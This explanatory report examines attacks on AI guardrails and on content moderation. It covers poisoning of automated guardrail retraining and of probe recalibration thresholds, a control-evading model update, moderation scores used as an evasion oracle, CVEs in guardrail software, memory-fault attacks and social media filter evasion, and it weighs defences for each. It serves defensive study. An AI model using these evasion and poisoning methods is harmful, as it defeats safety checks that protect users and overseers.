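*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has updated its commercial guardrail since April 2026. Sangfor runs a system that looks for threats the guardrail, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, has missed. The system also checks generated examples. Some of the threats come from customers, Sangfor's own testers and published research. Others come from live traffic, where software looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data and groups similar ones together. Groups of 30 or more conversations go to a human.

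Once a person confirms the threat, language models write about 4,000 examples related to it, some harmful and some harmless. Other software checks each label and selects the examples that are difficult for the current guardrail. The company then retrains the guardrail and deploys the new version only if its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false positives, is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. One update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's previous process took 40 to 90 hours.

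Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats by itself. The exception was an attack in a language in which the models could not write good examples. The company's own tests found large gains, such as a rise in F1 score from 22 to 99 on one kind of misinformation. A developer who gave up automatic updates to avoid poisoning would lose a lot of protection.

Ming and colleagues say that human confirmation keeps the process "hard to poison", but they report no poisoning test. This check should stop an attacker from passing off harmless traffic as a new threat. It helps less against the kind of attack in *Rapid Poison*, because the submissions are real jailbreaks and a person would be correct to confirm them. The danger comes afterwards, when a language model reads the submissions to write new examples.

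Sangfor's later checks would probably catch some of this. The label check should reject harmless text labelled as harmful. For a new category of harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones, so the guardrail is less likely to learn that the subject itself is dangerous. But the software that writes the examples and the software that checks them read the same evidence, so instructions hidden in it could influence both.

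The final test could miss narrow damage. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the guardrail misses 50 harmful requests and blocks 20 harmless ones. If poisoning made it block ten more harmless requests because they mention one company, F1 would fall by only half a point. Poisoning triggered by a secret phrase that isn't in the test set would not change the score. Sangfor can undo a bad update by going back to the previous version, since it retrains from the original base model each time. But it keeps the data from every accepted round, so undetected poison would go into all later versions.

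### Poisoned recalibration

Data can also change a guardrail without retraining. A linear probe uses a model's activations to score a prompt, and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Developers can choose the threshold by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts and allowing, say, 1% of them to be flagged. When they later replace the model under the probe, the scores may shift.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 tests on pairs of public models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1% to 15%. In another, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a check of ranking alone would have missed both problems.

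Scoring the stored prompts again and choosing a new threshold brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of this repair. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lands near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts use up the 1% allowance, and the threshold rises above the scores of every harmless prompt and almost every harmful one.

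| Data used to choose the new threshold | Poisoned share | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stored harmless prompts | None | 35% to 72% |
| Stored harmless prompts | 1% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| Live traffic | 1% | 15% to 49% |
| Live traffic | 2% | 0.9% to 1.8% |

A larger set of prompts offers some protection against this attack, though not against a backdoor, because the attacker has to fill the 1% allowance. A set of 10,000 prompts would take about 100 poisoned ones. This follows from how the threshold works, but Shire and Kim poisoned only sets of 1,000. They also assume that the attacker can write to the stored set and do not show that anyone can.

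Live traffic is easier to influence. An operator without stored prompts can choose the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. If the harmful share of traffic has grown, this method sets the threshold too high. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. An outsider could cause that by sending more harmful requests, but would need to send them around the time of an update.

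The researchers recorded their predictions as they went, mostly before running the tests, and reported the ones that failed. They also tested a different repair, which converts the new model's activations into the form the probe learned from. They predicted that, with this repair, poisoning 1% or less of the data would at least double or halve the false positive rate in 80% of cases or more. This happened in only 5 of 162 cases, which is good news for defenders. However, the repair often left the false positive rate wrong even with clean data, so it can't simply replace the other one.

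The researchers' second failed prediction was that an attacker who controlled the model update could not evade both of their automatic checks, one of ranking and one of the estimated false positive rate. In three of five runs, an attacked update greatly reduced detection of one category of harm without setting off either check. Their prediction that the attack would work on all three targeted categories was also wrong.

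After seeing these results, the researchers designed and tested a check that used 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category that the attacker had not used. At the stronger attack setting, it caught all eight cases in which an update had hidden a category from the probe. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. The check covers only the chosen categories and works only while the prompts stay secret.

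### Which checks would help?

Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who can edit a classifier's training data. This takes little effort and reduces the number of possible attackers, but whoever writes the data could still poison it. The writer may increasingly be an AI system, which the researchers also consider a possible attacker. Restricting staff access also doesn't prevent poisoning through submissions that a guardrail is meant to learn from.

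Two-person review, in which a second person must approve every change, works best when the change is small enough to read. A reviewer would probably object to 32 new examples that all label harmful requests as harmless, but could easily overlook them among thousands of synthetic examples. A separate model could first relabel the whole set and show people only the examples where its labels differ. If it disagreed with 1% of 33,000 correct labels, and the secret phrase did not fool it too, people would have about 360 examples to read, including the 32 poisoned ones. Bowers and colleagues mention exhaustive automated review but did not test it.

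Provenance records, which show where each example came from and who changed it, are most useful after someone has found a problem. If the records link each synthetic example to the submission behind it, the developer can remove everything that came from one attacker. But provenance records can't show that an example is safe. The poisoned submissions in *Rapid Poison* would have had accurate records, because they were real jailbreaks from outside sources.

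Integrity checks are easier for stored calibration prompts because the set is small and rarely needs to change. The developer can save a cryptographic fingerprint of the set and check the prompts against it before each recalibration. Adding ten prompts would change the fingerprint. Someone who can't edit the prompts should keep the fingerprint, since an insider who could change both would avoid detection.

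Held-out audits, which test the finished guardrail on examples kept out of training, can find damage that affects ordinary requests. An auditor could put different company names into the same harmless questions and compare how often the guardrail blocks each version. This would have exposed the attack on ChatGPT's name, since the classifier blocked less than 12% of requests that named other assistants. A held-out audit can't find a backdoor unless its test examples happen to include the secret phrase.

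For the most serious harms, a developer could train two classifiers on data controlled by separate teams and block a request if either one flags it. A backdoor phrase planted by someone on one team would fail unless someone on the other team planted the same phrase. This protects the system even if nobody finds the poison, but it takes more compute and could double the number of harmless requests blocked. The teams would also have to use different sources, because a poisoned jailbreak in both datasets could affect both classifiers.

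## Can moderation services, guardrail software and safety records be abused?

An attacker can also attack the ordinary computing parts that a guardrail relies on, instead of its training data. These may include an online service that returns scores, software that handles every request, memory that holds the text being checked, and records of what the guardrail blocked. Most weaknesses in these parts are familiar from other software, but some endanger data or machines that would have been safer without the guardrail.

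### Public scores as a test service

A moderation endpoint is an online service that returns a safety label or score for submitted content. The endpoint described in OpenAI's moderation guide scores text and images in 13 categories, such as harassment and violence. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. Developers use the scores to filter content, send it to a human reviewer or act against an account. The service is free, and calls do not count towards a customer's monthly usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*

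Suppose a forum uses this endpoint and blocks any post that scores above 0.5 for harassment. An attacker who tests drafts on the forum learns only whether each one gets through, and risks a ban. If the attacker sends the drafts to the endpoint instead, a drop in the score from 0.92 to 0.81 shows that the last change helped, and only the finished post reaches the forum. The endpoint serves as a surrogate model that the attacker doesn't have to train.

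OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists limits of 250 requests a minute, 5,000 requests a day and 10,000 tokens a minute for free accounts. The highest tier allows 5,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, with no daily cap. If each draft is 200 tokens long, a free account can test 50 drafts a minute. At that rate, it would take 20 minutes to send 1,000 queries, NIST's rough upper figure for evading a classifier. The limits are too generous to stop someone who wants to get a single post through. They are meant to keep the service available, and a lower cap would hurt small forums first.

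OpenAI could look for accounts that submit long runs of nearly identical drafts, although a developer tuning a legitimate filter does the same thing. The forum can't see these queries, so its best protection is to combine the public score with something an outsider can't query, such as its own rules or the poster's account history.

Under the removal test, this is still evasion, though it takes less effort. Developers can also weaken the endpoint's protection. OpenAI's guide warns that a moderation step may return an error instead of scores, so an application that treats a missing score as a pass lets unchecked content through. If an application streams an answer, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may already have read all of it.

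### Using a safety score in reverse

A score that helps developers remove toxic text can also help others find it. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and cut harmful training data. Anyone with the same scores could keep the text those companies discarded, or train a model to write text that scores as more toxic.

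The best-known reversal of this kind comes from drug discovery. Urbina and colleagues, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), worked with software that proposes new molecules and normally favours those with a useful biological effect and low predicted toxicity. In simplified form, it looks for molecules with a high value of

S = a − λt,

where a is the predicted effect, t is the predicted toxicity and λ sets how heavily toxicity counts. The researchers changed the minus sign to a plus. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. They made none of them, so the result shows how easily someone can redirect a safety predictor, not how many of its proposals would have worked.

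A moderation score estimates whether a text breaks a policy, so it is less useful for seeking out harmful material than a toxicity predictor, which estimates the very property a poisoner wants. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan explains that OpenAI calibrated its scores to represent the probability of a violation, which makes them good for ranking content by how certain the violation is, but not by how bad it is. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence, and notes that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. A high score for "illicit" advice also doesn't mean that the advice works. The scores would therefore give a fairly good ranking to someone collecting abusive messages, since the words themselves do the harm, but not to someone looking for workable instructions.

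Closing public endpoints would do little to prevent this kind of abuse, since anyone can download an open-weight guardrail model and rank text with it privately. Restricting access makes more sense for specialised classifiers that have no public equivalent. OpenAI, for example, allows only approved organisations to use its classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API, a large public scorer, will run until 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. The announcement mentions new priorities, not abuse. When the API closes, attackers will no longer be able to use it as a free test service, and the forums that depend on it will lose a free filter.

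### Flaws in guardrail libraries and gateways

Many developers install a guardrail as a library, ready-made code that runs inside their own program. Others use a gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's applications to various AI models. A gateway can run guardrails on all of that traffic, and it usually holds the keys for the company's paid access to the models. An attacker who takes control of the gateway can read every prompt, steal the keys and switch the guardrails off.

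The table lists five published problems in two popular open-source products, the Guardrails AI library and the LiteLLM gateway.

| Problem | What the attacker needed | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI: configuration files (CVE-2024-45858) | A victim who loads a malicious file | None known when the flaw became public |
| Guardrails AI: malicious release (CVE-2026-45758) | A stolen staff credential | Yes, but the number of victims is unknown |
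| LiteLLM: guardrail tester (CVE-2026-40217) | An administrator's key | Attempts against decoy servers |
| LiteLLM: key check (CVE-2026-42208) | A network connection to the server | Yes, but without a confirmed theft |
| LiteLLM: tool previews (CVE-2026-42271) | Any valid key | Yes, but no details are public |

HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) describes the oldest of these. Guardrails AI could read its safety checks from a configuration file, and it ran some of the settings in that file as Python code. An attacker could post a file on a forum as a helpful set of checks, and anyone who loaded it would run the attacker's code. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2024, and they released a fix on 17 September. On the day of disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security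 Agency (CISA) rated exploitation as proof of concept only, according to GCVE (2024), a vulnerability database.

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the same library on PyPI. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which relays the project's advisory, traces the release to an access token stolen from an employee. The attacker added about 15 lines of code that downloaded and ran another program whenever a Linux application loaded the library. Researchers noticed within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

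NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* reports that the maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their own systems. This is only slightly reassuring, because the added code contacted a different server. According to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), anyone who installed the release should treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it.

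The attackers probably did not choose the Guardrails AI library because it was a guardrail. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) attributes the malicious release to a credential-stealing worm from the same Shai-Hulud family as the malware that carried text about weapons. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts more than 170 packages hit in the same campaign, most of them unrelated to AI safety. A company that installed Guardrails AI for protection took the same risk as it would have with any other package.

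LiteLLM's guardrail tester is a clearer case of a safety feature making a server easier to attack. Administrators can write their own guardrails in Python and try them on the server before using them. The server ran this code in a sandbox, but the sandbox mainly looked for forbidden words, which an attacker could avoid writing out. OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026) notes that code that escaped the sandbox had full control of the default installation. By default only an administrator could reach the tester, but Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws that could give an ordinary user control of the server.

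Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* recorded 569 requests to the tester on decoy servers between 15 April and 24 May 2026. Of these, 520 came on the first day and only checked whether the server would run submitted code. Attackers tried 47 keys, including the example key from LiteLLM's documentation. Later requests tried to read the server's stored keys or run commands, and these worked when Zenity Labs replayed them on a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM in its own lab. Decoys can show that attackers are looking for this flaw, but not how many real servers had a guessable key, and Zenity Labs names no victim.

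LiteLLM's other two flaws were not in guardrail code. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* describes a database query that attackers could misuse without a valid key, because it ran while the gateway was still checking the caller's key. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. The security company Sysdig observed attackers looking for three database tables of keys and settings. It called this "not a confirmed compromise", according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*.

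The remaining flaw let any user with a key run commands through a feature for previewing outside tools. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA had confirmed attacks, and that a flaw in another component could let attackers in without a key.

Under the removal test, the guardrail tester and the configuration files count against guardrails because neither would exist without them. The other two LiteLLM flaws would remain if a company turned off every guardrail but kept the gateway, which many companies use to manage costs and switch between models. Those two flaws count against guardrails only where a company installed the gateway to run guardrails.

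A simple permission check can also contain an ordinary programming mistake. HiddenLayer's advisory page lists two September 2026 flaws in Mistral Vibe, a coding agent that asks the user before running risky commands. In one, the agent automatically approved 31 commands without checking which files they touched. This flaw left a gap in the protection, but the agent would be no safer if it never asked for permission.

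### Updates and separation

Operators have reasons both to delay updates and to install them quickly. A company that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided the malicious version of Guardrails AI, which was available for about two hours. But attackers began probing LiteLLM's guardrail tester on the day the fix came out, and Sysdig saw attacks on the key check 36 hours after the advisory entered a public database. It makes sense for operators to delay routine releases but install security fixes as soon as they have checked that the package matches the project's public source code.

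Separation avoids some of this conflict because it limits what any one flaw can expose. A guardrail can read a prompt and return a verdict without the company's keys, administrator rights or, in most cases, an internet connection. If LiteLLM had tested custom guardrails in a separate process without any of these, an attacker who escaped the sandbox would have gained very little. A separate process adds some delay to each check and is one more thing that can fail, but these drawbacks are minor compared with the risk to a gateway that holds a whole company's credentials.

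### When the guardrail reads a corrupted copy

Even correct software depends on the hardware that stores its data. Many systems send one copy of a request to the guardrail and another to the model. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that corrupts only the guardrail's copy. The guardrail then approves the altered request, while the model receives the original.

These attacks rely on memory faults, in which one program's activity changes bits that belong to another program on the same machine. In tests on 50 harmful prompts, three ways of corrupting the guardrail's copy in memory got past it 72%, 82% and 94% of the time. The attacks must also get past the model's own refusal training, which an existing jailbreak tool did for 82% of prompts.

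They report overall success rates between 57% and 77%, but these come from multiplying separate probabilities. For one version of the attack, the calculation is

0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75,

where 0.973 is the chance of causing the memory fault, taken from earlier research on hardware. The researchers did not measure that chance against a guardrail in operation. A fault somewhere in memory is also much easier to cause than one in the right place during the short time when the guardrail is reading a request.

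The calculation also leaves out other steps. The attacker must know how the system is built and get their own program onto the same physical machine as the guardrail. They must also disable the component that rewrites users' requests, if the system has one. If getting onto the machine and disabling the component each worked half the time, the 75% would fall to about 19%. The jailbreak tool needs a model's weights, so to attack a private model, the attacker would have to develop the prompt on a public one and hope it also works on the private one.

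For now, this attack is a much smaller worry than a gateway with a default key. But it exposes the assumption that the guardrail and the model receive the same text, which testing the guardrail's accuracy would never reveal. An operator could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the text the guardrail has checked and the text the model is about to receive, and stop if they differ. This would not catch every fault, because some of the corruption in the study changed the weight the guardrail gave to words rather than the words themselves. Running the guardrail on machines that no other customer shares would shut out the attacker's program, but it would cost more. A linear probe has some protection because it needs no second copy of the request.

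### Flagged conversations and identity documents

Safety records are valuable to a thief because the guardrail has already sorted them. Flagged conversations contain an unusually large share of messages about violence, sex, self-harm and crime, which a blackmailer would otherwise have to search for in a general archive.

Identity checks create another store of sensitive data. Services ask for identity documents to keep children away from adult content or to decide who may use a powerful model. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that an attacker had gained access to a company that handled some of its customer support. Discord estimated that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, which the company held because these users had appealed decisions about their age.

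This passes the removal test, since without the age check most of those users would have had no reason to send Discord a passport. It also shows how false positives can create a privacy risk. If an automated age check wrongly classed 1% of ten million adults as children, 100,000 people would have to send in a document or lose access. A company can delete documents promptly after automated checks and still accumulate them in appeals, where a person must review each one.

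The best-known data exposures at AI companies have involved more ordinary records than safety logs. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen some API customers' names and email addresses, but no chats or identity documents, from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. These cases show that AI companies and their suppliers can lose the kinds of data that safety logs contain.

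Data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what a task requires, gives the strongest protection because nobody can steal a document that a company doesn't have. After an age check, the company can keep the answer "over 18" and delete the passport photo. If someone later alleges fraud, the company can't re-examine the photo, but it can ask for the document again. Minimisation is harder for flagged conversations because a reviewer who sees only the classifier's score can't tell whether it was right, and developers need the text of new jailbreaks to improve their guardrails.

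Short retention reduces the size of a breach. Suppose a service receives the earlier example's million requests every day and flags about 600 of them. If it keeps flagged conversations for two years, as Anthropic may, it will accumulate more than 430,000. With a 30-day limit, it will hold about 18,000. But the shorter limit would make it harder to notice someone probing a guardrail slowly over several months, and a developer who discovered poisoned training data might no longer be able to trace it. A reasonable compromise is to delete most flagged conversations within weeks and keep the few that a reviewer has confirmed as serious. Short retention helps much less against an intruder who stays in the system and copies new records as they arrive.

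Records that a company has to keep can be isolated from each other. If identity documents and flagged conversations are in separate systems with separate keys, someone who breaks into one system gets only the documents or only the conversations, though people may have given their names in the conversations. Investigators who need to connect the two can request access case by case, which slows them down. The company also has to hold its suppliers to the same rules. Discord's documents were exposed through an outside company's support system, where separation inside Discord's own network could not have protected them.

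## What happened when social media platforms filtered content?

Social media companies have filtered what people post for much longer than AI developers have filtered conversations. When a platform restricts a word or a video, some users respell the word or edit the video, and the platform then extends the rule to cover those changes. Each extension can also remove posts that broke no rule. Researchers have measured parts of this cycle for about a decade, so there is some evidence on whether filtering still helps once people learn to get around it.

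### Restricted tags on Instagram

In 2012, after press reports about online communities that promote eating disorders, Instagram blocked searches for some of the tags these communities used and added warnings to others. Members responded by changing the tags' spelling. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) found that these variants became more complex over time. Participation and support for disordered eating were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used them. *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (Georgia Tech, 2016) reported that posts with these variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community.

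*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a later study of more than two million posts, found that respelling became more frequent over time. The variants also moved further from the original words, as the title illustrates. Newcomers drove much of this change, so the practice was not limited to people who remembered the original ban.

Georgia Tech claimed in the headline of its press release that banning words makes the problem worse, but the study can't establish that. People who searched for a misspelled tag were probably more committed to begin with, so the restrictions may have separated them from other users without making anyone more committed. The restrictions may also have kept curious teenagers from finding these posts by typing the obvious word, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a study of people who kept posting.

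Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations first, or adding recovery-related terms to the search suggestions. Keeping the tags searchable would give people less reason to respell them, but it would also leave the posts easy to find.

### Coded language on TikTok

Some people change their wording to avoid automated moderation, which researchers call algospeak. Common examples are "seggs" for sex and "unalive" for death or suicide. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, the researcher Daniel Klug explains that TikTok soon starts detecting spellings such as "B00BS", and users then move on to new codes, images or gestures.

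Many of these users are not trying to post anything forbidden. One creator of educational videos about sexual assault told interviewers that TikTok had removed a video for harassment or bullying because the word "harassment" appeared on screen. Creators can only guess what triggered a removal, so the word may not have been the cause. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a study of language on TikTok, argues that moderation falls disproportionately on marginalised users, who then find ways to avoid the affected words.

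Openly hateful material often stays online. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked far-right videos that shared popular sounds and found that very few disappeared, even when the audio or text was explicitly hateful. The study links this partly to TikTok's reliance on users to report violations. Karo, Divon and Hallinan (2026), in *The TikTok Caliphate*, found that propaganda from supporters of ISIS and al-Qaeda stays on TikTok despite its stated zero-tolerance policy. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) describes coded communication on TikTok as multimodal, so a filter that reads only text can miss part of the message.

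Users may also avoid words that no rule forbids. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined captions from 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots, taken from 96 YouTube channels. Most of these channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters in some sensitive words. Zhao did not count other kinds of alteration, so the share of channels that altered words is probably higher. But creators wrote most sensitive words normally, altering 5.5% of words about killing and 3.2% of words about death.

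Zhao then restored the original words and ran a 5% sample of the captions through two commercial tools that creators use to check for sensitive language. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and about 4,000 flags fell on words that creators had left alone. A Douyin vice-president had said that the restrictions applied only to e-commerce and that some word bans were just rumours. Zhao concludes that creators respond to what they believe about moderation and don't trust the platform's assurances. But neither the tools nor the vice-president's informal statement shows what Douyin actually filters, so some of the alterations may have been necessary.

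Creators seem to alter words more selectively when the rules are clear. Chinese advertising law restricts superlatives such as "first" and "most". Creators altered 3.0% of these words in videos with a paid advertisement, compared with 2.2% in their other videos from the same day. They altered words about drugs and poison less often in the videos with advertisements (2.6% compared with 5.4%). Only 498 videos had paid advertisements, so these differences are less certain than the overall pattern.

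A filter's false positive rate doesn't include this kind of self-censorship, because the filter can't block a word that people have stopped using.

### How far can a code go?

A code that confuses a filter can also confuse readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe someone spreading harmful material as trying to maximise

U(d) × (1 − D(d)),

where d is how heavily the text is altered, U(d) is the share of the audience that still understands it, and D(d) is the probability that moderation detects it. Suppose everyone understands a plain post but the filter catches it 95% of the time. On average, its message reaches 5% of the audience. A moderately coded post that 80% of people understand and the filter catches half the time reaches 40%. If heavy coding reduces understanding to 20% and detection to 10%, the message reaches only 18%. The writer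 therefore does best with a moderate code, which the filter still has a fair chance of catching.

The researchers tested this trade-off by writing 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altering each one in seven ways and at five levels, which produced 700 texts. They asked seven language models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the altered words. Replacing important words with unrelated code words was especially effective at evading detection. An estimated 1.7 to 3.7 replacements, depending on the model, got half of the statements past it. But the models' ability to reconstruct the words fell below half after only 0.5 to 1.2 replacements, so all seven could no longer recover the meaning before they stopped detecting the misinformation.

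GPT-4o-mini could usually reconstruct statements written with odd spellings, but it still flagged more than 80% of them at the highest level of alteration.

The test had no human readers. Members of a community share jokes and references that the models lacked, so they could probably understand more heavily coded language. The test may be a better guide to how well strangers would understand it, and most users of large public platforms are strangers to one another.

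### Matching copies of images and videos

A platform that has already identified a harmful picture can block copies without interpreting the picture again. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint is unsuitable for this because changing one pixel changes the whole fingerprint, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which tolerate small edits. A simple method shrinks the picture, keeps its broad pattern of light and dark, and converts that pattern into a string of bits. Two pictures x and y match if

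H(h(x), h(y)) ≤ T,

where h(x) and h(y) are their hashes, H counts the bits that differ, and T is a threshold.

With a 256-bit hash and a threshold of 30, an edited copy that differs by 20 bits still matches, but one that differs by 40 does not. Raising the threshold to 40 would catch both copies and make it more likely that unrelated pictures match. An attacker can exploit either kind of error. Hash evasion means editing a forbidden picture until it no longer matches, and a collision is a different picture, possibly harmless, that matches a forbidden one. (Recovering a picture from its hash is a separate problem.)

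In March 2019, a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people. Facebook said it received the first user report 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, according to Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*. Before Facebook knew about the video, someone had already posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan.

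Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the New Zealand shooting video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so were online before Facebook removed them. Screen recordings were harder to match, so the company added audio matching. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions through a database used by several technology companies. In Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*, a Facebook executive blames a core group of people who kept uploading versions edited to avoid detection.

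Of the copies of the video that Facebook found, it blocked about 80% before anyone could watch them there, but nobody knows how many it missed. If it missed 300,000, the true figure would be 67%. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found copies still on Facebook a year later. The number of blocked uploads may also exaggerate how far the video would have spread, because one person could try to upload it many times.

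Researchers disagree about how well perceptual hashes resist deliberate evasion. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, a large test, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) got more than 99.9% of images past the hashing systems they studied, with only black-box access and while preserving the images' content. But *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* found that three widely used algorithms, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, were notably robust to black-box evasion. It attributes this partly to random variation in how the algorithms generate hashes.

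The studies may disagree partly because they allowed different amounts of visible change. Someone spreading a video of a shooting may not mind if the picture gets worse. Ordinary copying, such as the Christchurch screen recordings, can also cause problems for a matching system, even when nobody has studied its algorithm.

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos against known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud, using an algorithm it had developed called NeuralHash. This approach is called client-side scanning because the matching takes place on the user's device, which also gives attackers a copy of the algorithm. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks could evade NeuralHash even without using its internal calculations, and that attacks using them needed only minor changes to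 the image.

Collisions are more troubling for innocent users. Struppek and colleagues warn that an attacker could use harmless-looking pictures to frame someone, and that a government or organisation controlling the system could spread such pictures on social media and identify who downloaded them. These attacks pass the removal test because, without the matching system, nobody could use a harmless picture to make a phone report its owner.

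Apple planned to have a person review an account only after about 30 matches, so one forged picture would not have triggered a review. Struppek and colleagues recommend computing a second hash on the company's servers, where attackers can't inspect the procedure. If a forged picture had a 10% chance of passing this second check, an attacker would need to plant about 300 of them to expect 30 matches. This makes framing harder but does nothing against evasion, because the second check examines only pictures that the phone has already matched. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

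### Complaints as a weapon

Platforms also depend on user complaints, which people can use to silence someone who has broken no rule. Meta, which owns Facebook, calls this mass reporting and defines it as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content incorrectly taken down. In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher (2021) announced that Meta had removed a network in Vietnam for this practice. Its members used real and duplicate accounts to submit hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against government critics, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. BusinessWorld reports that Meta had already removed another Vietnamese group, E47, which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked.

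JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes similar abuse by an operation linked to Bolivia's government and ruling party, which combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures. These cases are good evidence that organised groups abuse complaint systems, but they do not show how many of the complaints led to wrongful removals.

If a platform automatically hides a post after 50 complaints, an attacker with 50 accounts can get any post hidden. Having a person review each complaint better protects the person who posted, but several thousand false complaints can delay the review of genuine ones. The platform could count complaints from connected accounts as one, or give less weight to people whose earlier complaints were wrong. But it can't ignore a sudden wave of complaints, because a livestreamed shooting would cause one too.

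Copyright complaints are easier to abuse because the law encourages platforms to act on them quickly. In the United States, a platform can avoid liability for a user's infringement by promptly removing the material after a valid complaint. The user can object, but the material usually stays offline for another 10 to 14 business days. That may be long enough to ruin a product launch or keep a political video offline until after an election.

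In 2019, YouTube sued a man in Nebraska, alleging that he had filed false copyright claims against people who made Minecraft videos and demanded money to withdraw them. Three copyright strikes could close a channel. Anyone who objects to a claim must give the claimant their name and address, and YouTube suspected that the man had used this process to find out where one creator lived. He settled the case for $25,000 and apologised. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common fraudulent claims are.

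Both kinds of abuse pass the removal test, because without a complaint system an outsider couldn't get the platform to remove someone else's post. Abolishing complaints would protect these victims but make it much harder for other people to get threats or stolen work removed.

### Did moderation still reduce harm?

The evidence suggests that moderation reduces how many people see harmful material, even though determined users get around it. Christchurch is the clearest case. Many of the 1.2 million blocked uploads would otherwise have shown Facebook users another copy of the video, even if some were repeated attempts by the same people.

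Moderation seems to have less effect on people already committed to a harmful community. When Reddit made two toxic communities harder to reach, those communities gained fewer new members, but existing members' behaviour did not improve. The Instagram restrictions may also have kept newcomers from finding the tags, but Chancellor and colleagues studied only the people who stayed.

This evidence measures posts, copies and participation, not the resulting harm, such as new cases of eating disorders or attacks inspired by a video. The estimated benefit of filtering therefore depends on how much harm comes from casual exposure and how much from a small group of committed users.

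### How well does the comparison fit AI filters?

AI filters and social media moderation share several problems. In both cases, users adapt when they see that something has been blocked, and they often have to guess why. People tried to work out what the blocked names in ChatGPT had in common, much as Chinese creators tried to guess Douyin's forbidden words. False positives also harm users in both settings, for example by blocking a biology student's question or an educational video about assault.

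Unlike a coded social media post, a coded request to an AI assistant doesn't have to make sense to strangers. Only the assistant has to understand it, and the user can explain the code first. In the expression used by Fillies and colleagues, U(d) could therefore stay close to 1 even when d is large. The main limit is whether the assistant can follow the code and still give a useful answer.

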